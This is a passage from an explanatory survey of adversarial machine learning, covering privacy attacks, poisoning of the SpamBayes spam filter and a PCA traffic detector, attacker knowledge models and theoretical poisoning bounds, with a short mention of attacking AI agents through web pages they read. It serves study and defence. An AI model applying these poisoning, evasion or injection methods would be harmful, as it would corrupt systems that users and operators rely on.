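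An attack can greatly increase a model's computation without denying anyone service. Gu and colleagues note that the effect on service depends on how much spare time the system has, whether it limits computation, and whether other users share its hardware. Papernot and colleagues had similarly called availability "ill defined for a model in isolation". The 46-fold increase reported in *OverThink* is good evidence that an attacker can waste an operator's computation, but weaker evidence that users would lose access.

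The 2010 definition can include slowdown attacks because it describes false positives as the usual cause of denial of service, not a requirement. The 2006 and 2011 definitions require classification errors, and a slowdown attack may cause none. The formal game from 2010 also excludes these attacks, because the score for a correct verdict does not depend on how long the verdict takes.

### Privacy and differential privacy

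The 2006 paper mentioned that an attack might make a learner reveal information about its internal state, but its scheme had no category for this kind of violation. Huang and colleagues added one, privacy, in 2011. In a privacy violation, the attacker uses a learner's responses to infer confidential information used in training.

Suppose a hospital releases a model trained on patient records. An exploratory attacker could probe the model to learn about the patients. A causative attacker who can supply some of the records could choose ones that make the model reveal more about the other records.

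Huang and colleagues could draw on an existing body of research that had recently found a strong formal definition. This was differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006. Let M be a randomized procedure that takes a database and releases an answer, such as an average or a trained classifier. Two databases are neighbors if they differ in one row. M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbors D₁ and D₂ and every possible answer t,

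log [ Pr(M(D₁) = t) / Pr(M(D₂) = t) ] ≤ ε

Changing one person's record can therefore change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so an answer with a 10% chance would still have a chance of about 9% to 11%. When ε is 5, the factor is about 148, so the guarantee is very weak.

The usual method adds random noise to the answer. The scale of the noise is the largest change that one row could make to the answer, divided by ε. If the answer is the average of n numbers between 0 and 1, one row can change it by at most 1/n, so the scale is 1/(nε). With ε = 0.1, that is 0.01 for a database of 1,000 people and 0.1 for a database of 100, so answers from the smaller database are less useful. Huang and colleagues applied this method to a type of classifier called a support vector machine by adding noise to its learned weights. They also cited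 proofs that no method can offer both very strong privacy and very high accuracy.

The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows every row but one and has unlimited computing power. Such an attacker could simulate M for each possible value of the missing row and see which simulation best matches the real answers. But if ε is small enough, the simulations will be too similar to tell apart unless the attacker can collect a very large number of answers. Huang and colleagues noted that this remains true even if the attacker chose all the other rows, so the guarantee covers causative attacks as well as exploratory ones. They had hoped that randomization would also help against integrity and availability attacks, but knew of few positive results.

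Differential privacy does not hide general patterns. If smokers in the records often develop a certain disease, the model can reveal this, and anyone can use that pattern to make inferences about a smoker they know.

By 2016, the privacy category had gained more specific attacks. Papernot and colleagues listed membership tests, now usually called membership inference, in which the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If every record came from a patient with the same disease, a positive result would reveal that person's diagnosis. Attackers can often exploit models' tendency to make more confident predictions on their training examples. Differential privacy limits all such tests. If a model is released with ε = 0.1, a test that wrongly flags 5% of people outside the training data can correctly flag at most about 5.5% of those in it.

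In training-data extraction, the attacker uses the model's predictions to recover training records. Papernot and colleagues attributed the risk to memorization, since models have enough capacity to store parts of their training data. An attacker who already knows part of a record may also be able to use the model to fill in the rest.

They treated the model's confidentiality as a related goal, because its parameters can be valuable intellectual property. The 2011 definition concerns the secrecy or privacy of the system's users, so it fits model theft less well. Gu and colleagues describe another kind of leak. When a model takes longer on some inputs than on others, slowdown attacks become possible, but an observer can also infer something about the model's internal state from the timing, without making it do any extra work.

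## Targeted and indiscriminate attacks, shown on the SpamBayes filter

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues described specificity, the third axis of their scheme, as "a continuous spectrum". At the targeted end, the attacker cares about one input or a small set of them. At the indiscriminate end, the attacker has a more flexible goal covering a very general class of inputs, such as any false negative. Someone who wants a filter to block all the mail from one company falls in between.

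In the formal games, an attack's specificity determines which errors count most. Suppose a firm wants a filter to block a rival's bid for a contract. The firm might get 100 points if the filter blocks the bid and nothing for any other blocked message. A spammer who wants the owner to abandon the filter might instead get 1 point for every legitimate message it blocks. If a poisoned filter blocks 300 legitimate messages but delivers the bid, the spammer gets 300 points and the firm gets none. If it blocks only the bid, the firm gets 100 points and the spammer gets 1.

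An indiscriminate goal makes an integrity attack easier. In the 2006 table, the attacker only has to get any one intrusion past the detector. An availability attack becomes harder with this goal, because the attacker has to cause enough errors to make the whole learner unusable.

The Berkeley group's main demonstration of the scheme used SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) described two causative availability attacks on it, one near each end of the scale from indiscriminate to targeted. The dictionary attack is meant to make the filter block as much legitimate mail as possible, and the focused attack is meant to make it block one particular message.

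### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes developed from Paul Graham's filter. Gary Robinson's *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* (Linux Journal, 2003) explains how he slightly changed Graham's word scores, added a way to handle rare words, and combined the scores in a new way.

The filter splits each message into words, pieces of web addresses and parts of the header, all of which count as "words" below. It records only whether a word occurs in a message, not how often. Each word gets a raw score from Graham's formula, without the doubling of g:

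P = (b / B) / (b / B + g / G)

Here b and g count the spam and legitimate messages that contain the word, and B and G are again the totals.

Raw scores are unreliable for rare words. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, a doctoral thesis, gives the example of "floccinaucinihilipilification". If it occurred in one spam and nowhere else, its raw score would be 1, and it would dominate the verdict on any later message that contained it. SpamBayes therefore mixes the raw score with a neutral 0.5, which by default has the same weight as one training message:

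f = (0.5 + nP) / (1 + n)

In this formula, n is the number of training messages that contain the word. The long word now scores 0.75.

To classify a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines these k scores with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher developed for combining independent tests:

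S = 1 − χ²₂ₖ(−2 Σ ln f)

H = 1 − χ²₂ₖ(−2 Σ ln(1 − f))

I = (1 + S − H) / 2

χ²₂ₖ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. S is close to 1 when the words mostly point to spam, and H is close to 1 when they mostly point to legitimate mail. If the overall score I is at most 0.15, SpamBayes marks the message as legitimate, and if it is above 0.9, as spam. Anything in between gets the label "unsure".

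The developers wanted this third label because some messages resemble neither spam nor legitimate mail. SpamBayes' *Background Reading* describes how an earlier scoring method could produce equally strong evidence that a message was not spam and that it was not legitimate. But somebody has to look through the unsure messages, and Nelson and colleagues considered a legitimate message marked "unsure" nearly as bad for the user as one marked "spam".

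### Why rare words are easy to move

A rare word's score depends on only a few training messages, so an attacker can change it by adding a few more. Suppose an inbox contains 500 spams and 500 legitimate messages, and the attacker adds ten messages that the filter learns as spam. The table shows how the scores change for two words that occur in all ten.

| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spams with it | Score before | Score after |
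|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Common | 200 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

If SpamBayes judged a legitimate message only on ten such rare words, the message's overall score would rise from about 0.01 to about 0.98, well into the spam range. However, Huang and colleagues point out that although the scores of rare words are the easiest to change, these words are also less likely to appear in the victim's future mail.

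SpamBayes also scores each word separately, so adding a word to an attack message does not weaken the effect on the words already there. Raising a word's score generally raises the score of any message that contains it. Nelson and colleagues used these properties to derive both attacks from the single problem of choosing the attack message that maximizes the expected spam score of the victim's next legitimate message. An attacker who knows nothing about that legitimate message should include every possible word, while one who knows exactly what it will say needs only the words in it. Most attackers would have partial knowledge, such as the victim's language or profession.

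### Why a spam label is enough

The watch seller's attack worked only if the filter learned the seller's advice as legitimate mail. The attacks on SpamBayes require the filter to learn the attack messages as spam, which is much easier to achieve. Nelson and colleagues assumed that this always happens, and that the attacker can write any message body but has little control over the header.

Labeling the training data by hand does not help against this attack, because the attack messages are unsolicited and really are spam. A user who labels every one correctly still trains the filter to treat the words in them as evidence of spam.

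The assumption that the filter always learns from the attacker's mail is more questionable. It holds if the owner retrains on everything that arrives, which Nelson and colleagues considered common. Some owners retrain only on the filter's mistakes, and an attacker would then need messages that also get past the current filter. Nelson and colleagues thought such messages might be possible but did not test this. They also left out users who inspect the training data and delete suspicious messages.

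*Misleading Learners* (2009) added a third attack, which does need its messages to be labeled "legitimate". In this pseudospam attack, the spammer sends harmless text, such as newspaper articles, under the same kind of header as the spam that will follow. If the user accepts these messages as legitimate, the filter learns to associate that header with legitimate mail. When the attack messages made up 1% of the training set in Nelson's experiments, the share of the spammer's later mail that SpamBayes failed to mark as spam rose from about 10% to more than 80%. Nelson found the motivation for this attack less compelling because it depends on users making mistakes.

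### The dictionary attack

The dictionary attack uses a long word list because nobody can send a message containing every possible word. The researchers tried the 98,568 words of Aspell, an open-source spelling dictionary, and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. They also simulated the ideal attack with all possible words.

The researchers took their mail from a collection prepared for the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). It contains 92,189 messages, of which 39,399 are legitimate mail, based on the e-mail of the energy company Enron, and 52,790 are spam. They drew random sample inboxes from this collection, added attack messages, trained SpamBayes on them and tested it on messages it had not seen. Because each inbox mixes many people's mail, it suits a personal filter less well than a single filter trained on a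 whole organization's mail, which was one of the situations the researchers had in mind.

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues reported the following results on how SpamBayes classified legitimate mail when 1% of its training set was poisoned. Each inbox held about 1,000 messages, half of them spam.

| Attack | Legitimate | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
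| Usenet word list | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| All possible words | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

About ten messages were enough to make the filter mishandle a third to a half of legitimate mail. The Usenet list did more damage than the larger Aspell dictionary because it includes slang and common misspellings. About 26,600 of the Usenet words occur in the TREC mail, compared with 16,100 of the Aspell words.

SpamBayes marked 80% of spam as spam before the attack and at least 98% afterwards, because the attack raised the scores of words in all kinds of mail. A spammer would therefore benefit only if the victim switched the filter off or searched the spam folder for missing mail. Barreno and colleagues thought that even a 10% false positive rate would make a spam filter unusable. That seems a reasonable guess, but they did not study how users respond.

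Nelson found that the same share of attack messages did less damage in larger inboxes. With 101 attack messages in an inbox of 10,000, SpamBayes marked 18% of legitimate mail as spam or unsure after the Aspell attack, compared with 34% in the smaller inboxes. After the Usenet attack, it marked 37%, compared with 53%.

The attacker also has to send more text than the 1% figure suggests, because each attack message contains an entire dictionary. When Nelson and colleagues poisoned 2% of a 10,000-message inbox with Aspell messages, the attack contained seven times as many words as all the original mail. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, wondered how big the messages had to be and suggested limiting the number of words the filter learns from each one. Nelson replied to this kind of proposal in the thesis, arguing that an attacker could split the dictionary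 across more messages or choose the words better. A list of only 25,000 Usenet words did slightly more damage than the whole Aspell dictionary.

Mason also wrote that a 2004 technical report had described a very similar attack, and that he hadn't seen spammers use it in the four years since. Nelson's thesis reproduces a few messages that the group's colleagues had received between 2006 and 2010. They consist of long strings of words such as "asphyxiate" and "bladderwort", with no sales pitch. Nelson called this strong evidence that some may have been attacks on the recipients' filters, but had not seen enough such messages to poison a large commercial filter. The sender's purpose is hard to infer from the text alone, since someone testing which words get through a filter might send similar messages.

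The experiments cover only SpamBayes. BogoFilter and the filter in the Thunderbird mail program use the same learning method, so they are probably vulnerable too. SpamAssassin also uses it, but combines it with hand-written rules, which might weaken or cancel out the attack.

### The focused attack

In the focused attack, the attacker knows something about a message the victim will receive. A company competing for a contract might send the victim spam containing the names of a rival firm, its products and its employees. If bids follow a standard template, the attacker can include its wording too. After the filter trains on this spam, it is more likely to classify the rival's bid as spam.

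Barreno and colleagues simulated this by giving the attacker a percentage of the words in a legitimate message. They again poisoned 1% of an inbox of about 1,000 messages and averaged the results over 35 target messages.

| Target's words guessed | Target marked legitimate | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 14% | 86% |

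An attacker who knew half the words in the target message could nearly always keep SpamBayes from marking it legitimate, but the filter usually marked it only as "unsure". A victim who checks the unsure folder would still find the bid. To get the message into the spam folder reliably, the attacker needs to know most of its words.

A partial guess works because the attack raises the scores of the guessed words much more than it lowers the scores of the others. Words missing from the attack score slightly lower because the total number of spams grows while the number containing those words stays the same.

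The results depend on how the researchers set up the test. In 2008, an attacker who had a 50% chance of guessing each word in the target and sent 100 messages to an inbox of 5,000 succeeded against only 32% of targets. Two years later, Nelson reported a success rate above 90% with 101 messages in an inbox of 10,000, although the attack messages made up half as large a share of the training set. Nelson gave the attacker exactly half the words of each target and used only targets with more than 100 words. These changes made the test more consistent, but the higher figure is little evidence of how well the attack works on short messages.

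The dictionary attack suits an attacker who knows almost nothing about the victim, but its messages are enormous and the damage is obvious. Focused attack messages are about as long as ordinary mail and don't affect most other mail, so the victim may never learn that a message is missing. The group also tested a defense against both attacks that measures how each training message affects the filter's accuracy. Focused attack messages were harder to detect this way.

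### Three meanings of "targeted"

The focused attack fits the 2010 definition of targeted because it aims at one message. The Berkeley papers also call attacks on one victim targeted, such as the 2006 table's attack on a single person or service. In the 2010 example of an inbox flooded with replies to forged spam, Barreno and colleagues conceded that the attacker cannot single out particular messages, but called the attack targeted if it aims at a particular inbox.

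These meanings can conflict. A dictionary attack on a single company is targeted in its choice of victim but indiscriminate in the mail it blocks.

Later researchers added a third meaning of "targeted", in which the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. For example, an attacker might want an image classifier to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, or might accept any mistake. Biggio and Roli call this error specificity and treat it separately from attack specificity, which concerns the inputs, users or services the attacker aims at. They warn that using "targeted" for both causes confusion.

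This distinction mattered little in the early schemes because they dealt mainly with two classes, so each input had only one possible wrong label. SpamBayes is an exception because it has three labels. A company that wants a rival's bid to go unread would much prefer that the filter label it "spam" rather than "unsure", while a spammer trying to make the filter useless could benefit from either label.

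## What the attacker knows and can change

The three axes describe what the attacker wants and whether they can influence training, but not what the attacker knows, how much data they can change, or in what way. For example, the scheme classifies the focused attack on SpamBayes the same way whether the attacker guesses 10% of the words in a rival's bid or knows all of them, because both attacks are causative, targeted and aimed at availability. Yet only the attacker who knows all the words can reliably get the bid into the spam folder.

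Huang and colleagues supplied much of this in 2011, and a group at the University of Cagliari in Italy then made it more systematic. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) described an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal combines two of the Berkeley axes, security violation and specificity, and the third axis, influence, is one part of capability. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), a chapter co-written with the Berkeley researchers Nelson and Rubinstein, used the same model.

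### Knowledge and Kerckhoffs' principle

Huang and colleagues asked what an attacker knows about the learning algorithm, the data, and the features (the measurements that represent each input, such as whether a message contains a certain word). They drew on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, because a system that depends on a secret fails once the secret gets out.

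Researchers advised designers to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. Anyone could read SpamBayes' source code, for example. A designer might keep a randomly chosen value secret, such as the learner's starting state, but this doesn't help if different starting states lead to the same classifier.

Features are sometimes easier to hide, especially if the designer built them for a particular task. But many features are standard, and any spammer would guess that a filter looks at words. An attacker may also be able to approximate unusual features with simpler ones.

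The data is the most realistic thing to keep secret, and organizations often have other reasons to protect it. But a spammer knows what spam they have sent to a filter, and anyone can find out which words are common in e-mail.

Assuming that the attacker knows too much is also a mistake. An attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can build an exact copy of the classifier and work out the best attack on it. A designer who always plans for this attacker may reject a system that would resist real attackers well. Huang and colleagues therefore recommended measuring how much each kind of knowledge helps the attacker.

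The Cagliari model adds the trained classifier's parameters and any feedback the attacker gets from it to the list. An attacker can have either without the rest. Someone who steals a filter's table of word scores doesn't need the mail it learned from, and John Graham-Cumming found his useful words by watching which messages got through.

### White-box, gray-box and black-box attacks

Later researchers usually reduce the attacker's knowledge and abilities to three labels. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the common definitions. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and knows how its developers trained it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial information, such as the model's design but not all its parameters.

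The labels are convenient but coarse. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of attacks that copy a model, distinguishes 24 combinations of attacker knowledge and argues that comparing two attacks makes sense only if both assume the same combination.

Some attackers have neither the model's parameters nor any of its outputs. They can still train a surrogate, a model of their own for the same task, design an attack against it and hope the attack transfers to the target. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, used transfer attacks to measure the value of keeping secret whether an image classifier's developers had trained it to resist attack.

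Fenaux and colleagues' experiments covered nine attacks and 181 classifiers. Attackers generally did better when their surrogate matched the target. One attack caused defended classifiers to mislabel 29% of a set of small images when the surrogate was also defended, but only 16% when it was not. However, when Fenaux and colleagues calculated the best strategies for both sides, hiding whether the model was defended helped the defender in only 11 of 18 combinations of attack and image set, and by about one percentage point at most. This is probably because defending the model is nearly always the better choice, so the attacker can guess that it is defended.

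Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security. The effect is small, which fits Kerckhoffs' principle at least as well as it fits their conclusion, although a single yes-or-no fact about a model reveals much less than its parameters would.

### Insertion and alteration

Huang and colleagues distinguished two models of an attacker's capability to corrupt data. In the insertion model, the attacker controls only a few data points but can choose them freely. In the alteration model, the attacker can change many or all of the points, but only to a limited degree.

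Spam fits the insertion model because a spammer can write any message but can't edit the rest of the victim's mail. The natural measure of such an attack is the number of messages it requires. For an attack that alters existing data, it is the total size of the changes.

An attacker may also be limited to one class of data. Outsiders can usually create only malicious examples, and Huang and colleagues left attacks by insiders who tamper with harmless examples to future research. Biggio and colleagues added the question of whether an attack changes the proportions of the classes, as a spammer does by sending more spam.

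Whether an attacker can control labels depends on the setting. The owner of a personal filter has no reason to mislabel mail on purpose, but a web-based mail service learns from many users, and some of them may be spammers who deliberately mislabel mail.

Control over features is often partial too. The sender of an e-mail decides what it says but not exactly when it arrives or what mail servers add to its header. The type of feature also matters. SpamBayes records only whether a word is present, so an attacker can't do much with any one word but can put thousands of them in a message. With a detector that measures quantities, by contrast, an attacker may be able to change a few features by very large amounts.

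### Poisoning a traffic detector

The Boiling Frog attack targeted a detector of this kind. The detector monitored Abilene, a backbone network in the United States, for unusual surges such as denial-of-service floods. Every five minutes it recorded the traffic volume on 54 links, so each data point was a list of 54 numbers.

The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. A few large flows dominated Abilene's traffic, and the volumes on different links tended to rise and fall together. As a result, four directions captured most of the variation. These directions span what the detector treats as the normal subspace. It raises an alarm when too much of a new reading lies outside it:

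‖(I − P)(x − c)‖² > Q

Here x is the new reading, c is the average reading, P projects onto the normal subspace, I is the identity matrix, and Q is the alarm threshold. The left side is the squared size of the part of the reading that normal variation can't explain.

A flood from one point in the network to another raises the traffic on every link along its route. Those links rarely surge together by that much, so the detector's model of normal traffic leaves a large part of the flood unexplained. To hide it, the attacker sends junk traffic, or chaff, along the same route while the detector is collecting training data. The chaff has to come in bursts, because a constant stream would only raise the average, which the detector subtracts. PCA builds the normal subspace from the directions of greatest variation, so the bursts turn that subspace toward the route, and the later flood looks more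 like an ordinary busy period.

Suppose there are only two links, and the normal readings lie close to a straight line. A flood that moves a reading 30 units at right angles to the line leaves 30 units unexplained. If chaff has turned the learned line 45 degrees toward the flood, about 21 units remain unexplained, and if it has turned the line 80 degrees, about 5 units do.

This attack follows the alteration model. Each data point is a five-minute interval, and the attacker can't insert extra ones. The attacker can add traffic to existing intervals but can't delay or remove other people's traffic or exceed a link's capacity. The detector learns from unlabeled traffic, so labels don't limit the attacker.

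Nelson compared three attackers who differ in what they know:

- The uninformed attacker knows nothing about the traffic and decides at random, in each interval, whether to add a fixed amount of chaff.
- The locally informed attacker sees the traffic on the link where the chaff enters the network. This attacker adds chaff only when that traffic is above a chosen level, usually its average, and adds more the further above it is.
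- The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Nobody could do this in practice, but it gives an idea of how bad such attacks could get.

Nelson trained the detector on one week of Abilene traffic from August 2004 and tested it on the next week's, simulating a flood on each of 144 routes in every five-minute interval. Without chaff, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When chaff raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28% against the locally informed attacker and 38% against the globally informed one. The uninformed attacker did the least damage.

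Seeing a single link therefore helped the attacker a good deal, while seeing everything else added comparatively little. Nelson's analysis suggests this is because even the globally informed attacker does best by putting all the chaff on the route of the planned flood. Knowing the algorithm also mattered. The globally informed attack, which Nelson had designed for PCA, was the least effective of the three against Antidote, a more robust detector that the group built.

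In the Boiling Frog attack, the attacker adds traffic, called chaff, in gradually increasing amounts. When the chaff grew by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks, and when it grew by 15%, the detector missed more than 70%. To reach a 50% miss rate in a single week, the attacker had to raise traffic by about 18% at once. The detector discarded abnormal readings each week, but on the slower schedules this removed only about 5% of the chaff.

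The comparison between one week and several is rough, because the Boiling Frog tests used simulated traffic. The real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector often performed poorly without any attack. Nelson reasonably argued that steady simulated traffic gave the detector the most favorable conditions, but an operator might not have relied on a detector that worked so unevenly on real data.

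### Feature space and real objects

A classifier works on lists of numbers, but an attacker has to send an e-mail, a program or network traffic. Huang and colleagues pointed out that this makes real attacks harder than they are in theory. An attacker who has calculated which feature values would get past a classifier must still find an object that produces them. Many objects may have the same features, and some combinations of features may match no object.

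An attacker can easily change the features SpamBayes uses, since adding a word to a message turns on that word's feature. The traffic detector's features are harder to change individually because flows on the Abilene network crossed 4.5 links on average, so an attacker who wants to raise the reading on one link will usually raise several others too.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, formalized the distinction. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into a list of features x = φ(z). In feature space, the attacker looks for a change δ such that the classifier gives x + δ the label the attacker wants. In problem space, the space of real objects, the attacker needs a modified object z′ that gets this label. For software, the attacker usually cannot invert φ to turn x + δ into a working program. The attacker must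 modify the program itself, which tends to change other features too. These side-effect features, as Pierazzi and colleagues call them, may help or hinder the attack.

They also listed four constraints that an attack on real objects should state:

1. Which changes the attacker can make. It may be possible to add code to a program but not to remove any.
2. What the object must still do. Altered malware has to remain harmful.
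3. Whether it would look genuine to a person who inspected it.
4. Whether it survives processing that involves no learning, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

An earlier attack on Android malware detectors failed the last of these. It added entries to the file where an app declares its permissions, and a defender could find and delete permissions that the app never used. Pierazzi and colleagues instead used automated software transplantation, which moves working code from one program into another. In experiments with a collection of 170,000 apps, they evaded both a leading detector and a version hardened against such attacks, usually taking only minutes per app.

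Constraints on real objects don't always protect the defender. They also affect which limits on alteration make sense. For an image, a natural limit is how much each pixel's value can change, because a larger change would be visible. A malware author can change a great many features, as long as the program still works and doesn't look suspicious.

### Which assumptions match real attackers

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people working with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported systems that gave outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion. The figure rose to 34.6% for evasion that did not require access to the model. Outsiders had no access to the training data of 71.6% of respondents, but some of these respondents used public data, which an attacker could corrupt before the company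 collected it. Almost half also built on third-party models, which might already be poisoned.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they would in practice. For example, most of the poisoning papers they considered let the attacker change 10% to 30% of the training data, but few respondents' systems would have allowed this. The respondents were volunteers, and many skipped questions, so the survey's exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

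Many white-box attacks use gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would affect the model's output. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that these attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders cannot see the model's parameters or outputs. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that a real intruder had ever used gradients to escape detection. Such evidence would be hard to find, since intruders have no reason to publish their methods.

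Microsoft's red team attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. Its 2025 paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, reported that simple techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. A model is usually one component of a larger system, and the most effective attacks often combined several weaknesses in that system.

White-box assumptions remain realistic when anyone can download a model's parameters, or when the attacker is an insider or has stolen them. Some researchers also make these assumptions on principle. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) cites Kerckhoffs' principle to justify tests in which the attacker knows the details of the detector, and adds that attackers may be able to infer or steal those details anyway. Such tests are a sound way to look for the worst case, but their results are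 little help in estimating how often such attacks will happen.

Research on AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks with software tools, has moved toward studying attackers with less access to the model. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) counted 77 papers on threats to agents that stated the attacker's access. About 52% assumed black-box access, 27% no access, 16% white-box and 5% gray-box. These figures describe researchers' assumptions and don't measure what attackers do. Assuming no access is still plausible, because an attacker can reach an agent through material it reads, such as a web page, which anyone can publish.

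## How much effort an attack needs: counting poisoned points and queries

Experiments like those on SpamBayes and the Abilene traffic detector can show that a particular attack works, but they can't rule out a better one. For this reason, Kloft and Laskov (2010) argued in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* that experiments alone cannot establish a learner's security. That requires a proof, and the proof needs a way to measure the attacker's effort. For attacks on training, theorists counted the poisoned examples an attacker has to supply, or their share of the training data. For attacks on a trained model, they counted queries, the inputs an attacker sends to the classifier to see how it labels them.

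### The share of bad data that no learner can tolerate

The oldest limit of this kind comes from Kearns and Li. Suppose an adversary controls a share η of the training examples and can put anything in them. In general, no learner can then reliably bring its error rate below ε if

η ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

The limit is about 9.1% of the training data for an error rate of 10%, and just under 1% for an error rate of 1%.

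The limit exists because an attacker with that share can make two different situations produce the same training data. Suppose 10% of a company's mail mentions mortgages, and a filter is trained on 100 honest messages, 10 of which mention mortgages and carry the correct label. The attacker adds 10 mortgage messages with the opposite label, which make up 9.1% of the new total of 110. Whichever label is correct, the training set now contains 10 mortgage messages marked as spam and 10 marked as legitimate, so the filter can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it will misclassify 10% of future mail.

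At or above the limit, collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same. Below the limit, a learner needs more examples as the share rises. *Sample Efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise* (1999) proves that this number grows at least as fast as ε/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors, where Δ is the gap between the attacker's share and the limit. With ε = 0.1, raising the share from 5% to 9% makes ε/Δ² about 2,000 times larger.

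Random mistakes do much less harm than deliberate ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* explains that many efficient learning methods have versions that reach any desired accuracy when labels flip at random, as long as the flip rate stays a fixed margin below one half. When an adversary chooses the bad examples, the error rate essentially cannot fall below their share of the data.

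Kearns and Li also found that some learners can tolerate the largest possible share of bad data and still run quickly. Learners that use examples of only one class generally tolerate less than those that use both. This suggests that intrusion detectors that learn only from normal behavior may also tolerate less, although the proofs concern simpler rules than these detectors use.

The limit is a poor guide to how a particular filter will perform. In the mortgage example the attacker needs false labels, which a spammer often can't arrange. A filter can also be unsafe when the attacker's share of the data is below the limit. When the attacker controls 1% of the data, the limit rules out only error rates below about 1%. At that level, the Aspell dictionary attack kept SpamBayes from recognizing about a third of legitimate mail, even though every attack message had the correct label. A better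 learner might have withstood the attack, but the limit can't be used to work out how much worse SpamBayes is than the best possible learner.

### Moving a sphere toward an intrusion

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues took the opposite approach and calculated how much effort it takes to defeat one specific learner. They chose the detector that retrains only on data it has accepted, which an attacker can gradually shift toward accepting an intrusion. It accepts anything within a distance R of the average of its training data, so the accepted region is a sphere, or its equivalent in more dimensions.

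Barreno and colleagues analyzed a worst case in which the attacker knows the algorithm, the features and the detector's current state, and supplies all the training data. In each round, the best place for new points is where the line from the center of the detector's sphere to the intrusion crosses the sphere's surface. Points closer to the center would move it less, and the detector would reject points further out.

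Let Mᵢ be the total number of points the attacker has placed by the end of round i. The older Mᵢ₋₁ points average to the old center, and the new ones lie one radius beyond it. The center therefore moves by R times the new points' share of the total:

R (Mᵢ − Mᵢ₋₁) / Mᵢ = R (1 − Mᵢ₋₁ / Mᵢ)

In the first round there are no older points, so the center moves a full radius. Adding up T rounds and dividing by R gives the total displacement, measured in radii:

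D = T − (M₁/M₂ + M₂/M₃ + … + M_(T−1)/M_T)

To get the most from a budget of M points, the attacker must make the sum in brackets as small as possible. If the attacker starts with one point, the fractions in the sum always multiply to 1/M. Numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the total should grow by the same factor every round:

Mᵢ = M^((i−1)/(T−1))

Each of the T − 1 fractions is then M^(−1/(T−1)). Putting this into the formula for D gives the largest displacement the attacker can achieve, and solving for M gives the smallest number of points that will do the job:

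D ≤ T − (T − 1) M^(−1/(T−1))

M ≥ ((T − 1) / (T − D))^(T−1)

With five rounds and 16 points, the best schedule doubles the total each time. The table measures positions in radii from the original center.

| Round | New points | Total points | Position of new points | New center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 16 | 3.5 | 3 |

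The center has moved three radii, and by the bound, moving it that far in five rounds takes at least (4/2)⁴ = 16 points. If the attacker had placed all 16 points in the first round, the center would have moved only one radius. Spreading them almost evenly over the five rounds would have moved it about 2.3 radii. Points added early make the average harder to move later, so the attacker should start with few points and add more in later rounds, much as the Boiling Frog attacker does with chaff.

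An attacker who spreads the attack over more rounds needs fewer points. Moving the center three radii takes 27 points in four rounds and 16 in five. As the number of rounds grows, the bound on the number of points falls toward e^(D−1) for a move of D radii, which is about 7.4 when D is 3. An attacker can't send part of a point, so sending one point per round uses the fewest. The center then moves by 1 radius, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and passes three radii with the eleventh point.

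These numbers are tiny because the detector has no honest data. If it starts with N clean points, the first attack point moves the center by only 1/(N + 1) of a radius, the next by 1/(N + 2), and so on. After M points the total is at most ln(1 + M/N), so the attacker needs

M ≥ N (e^D − 1)

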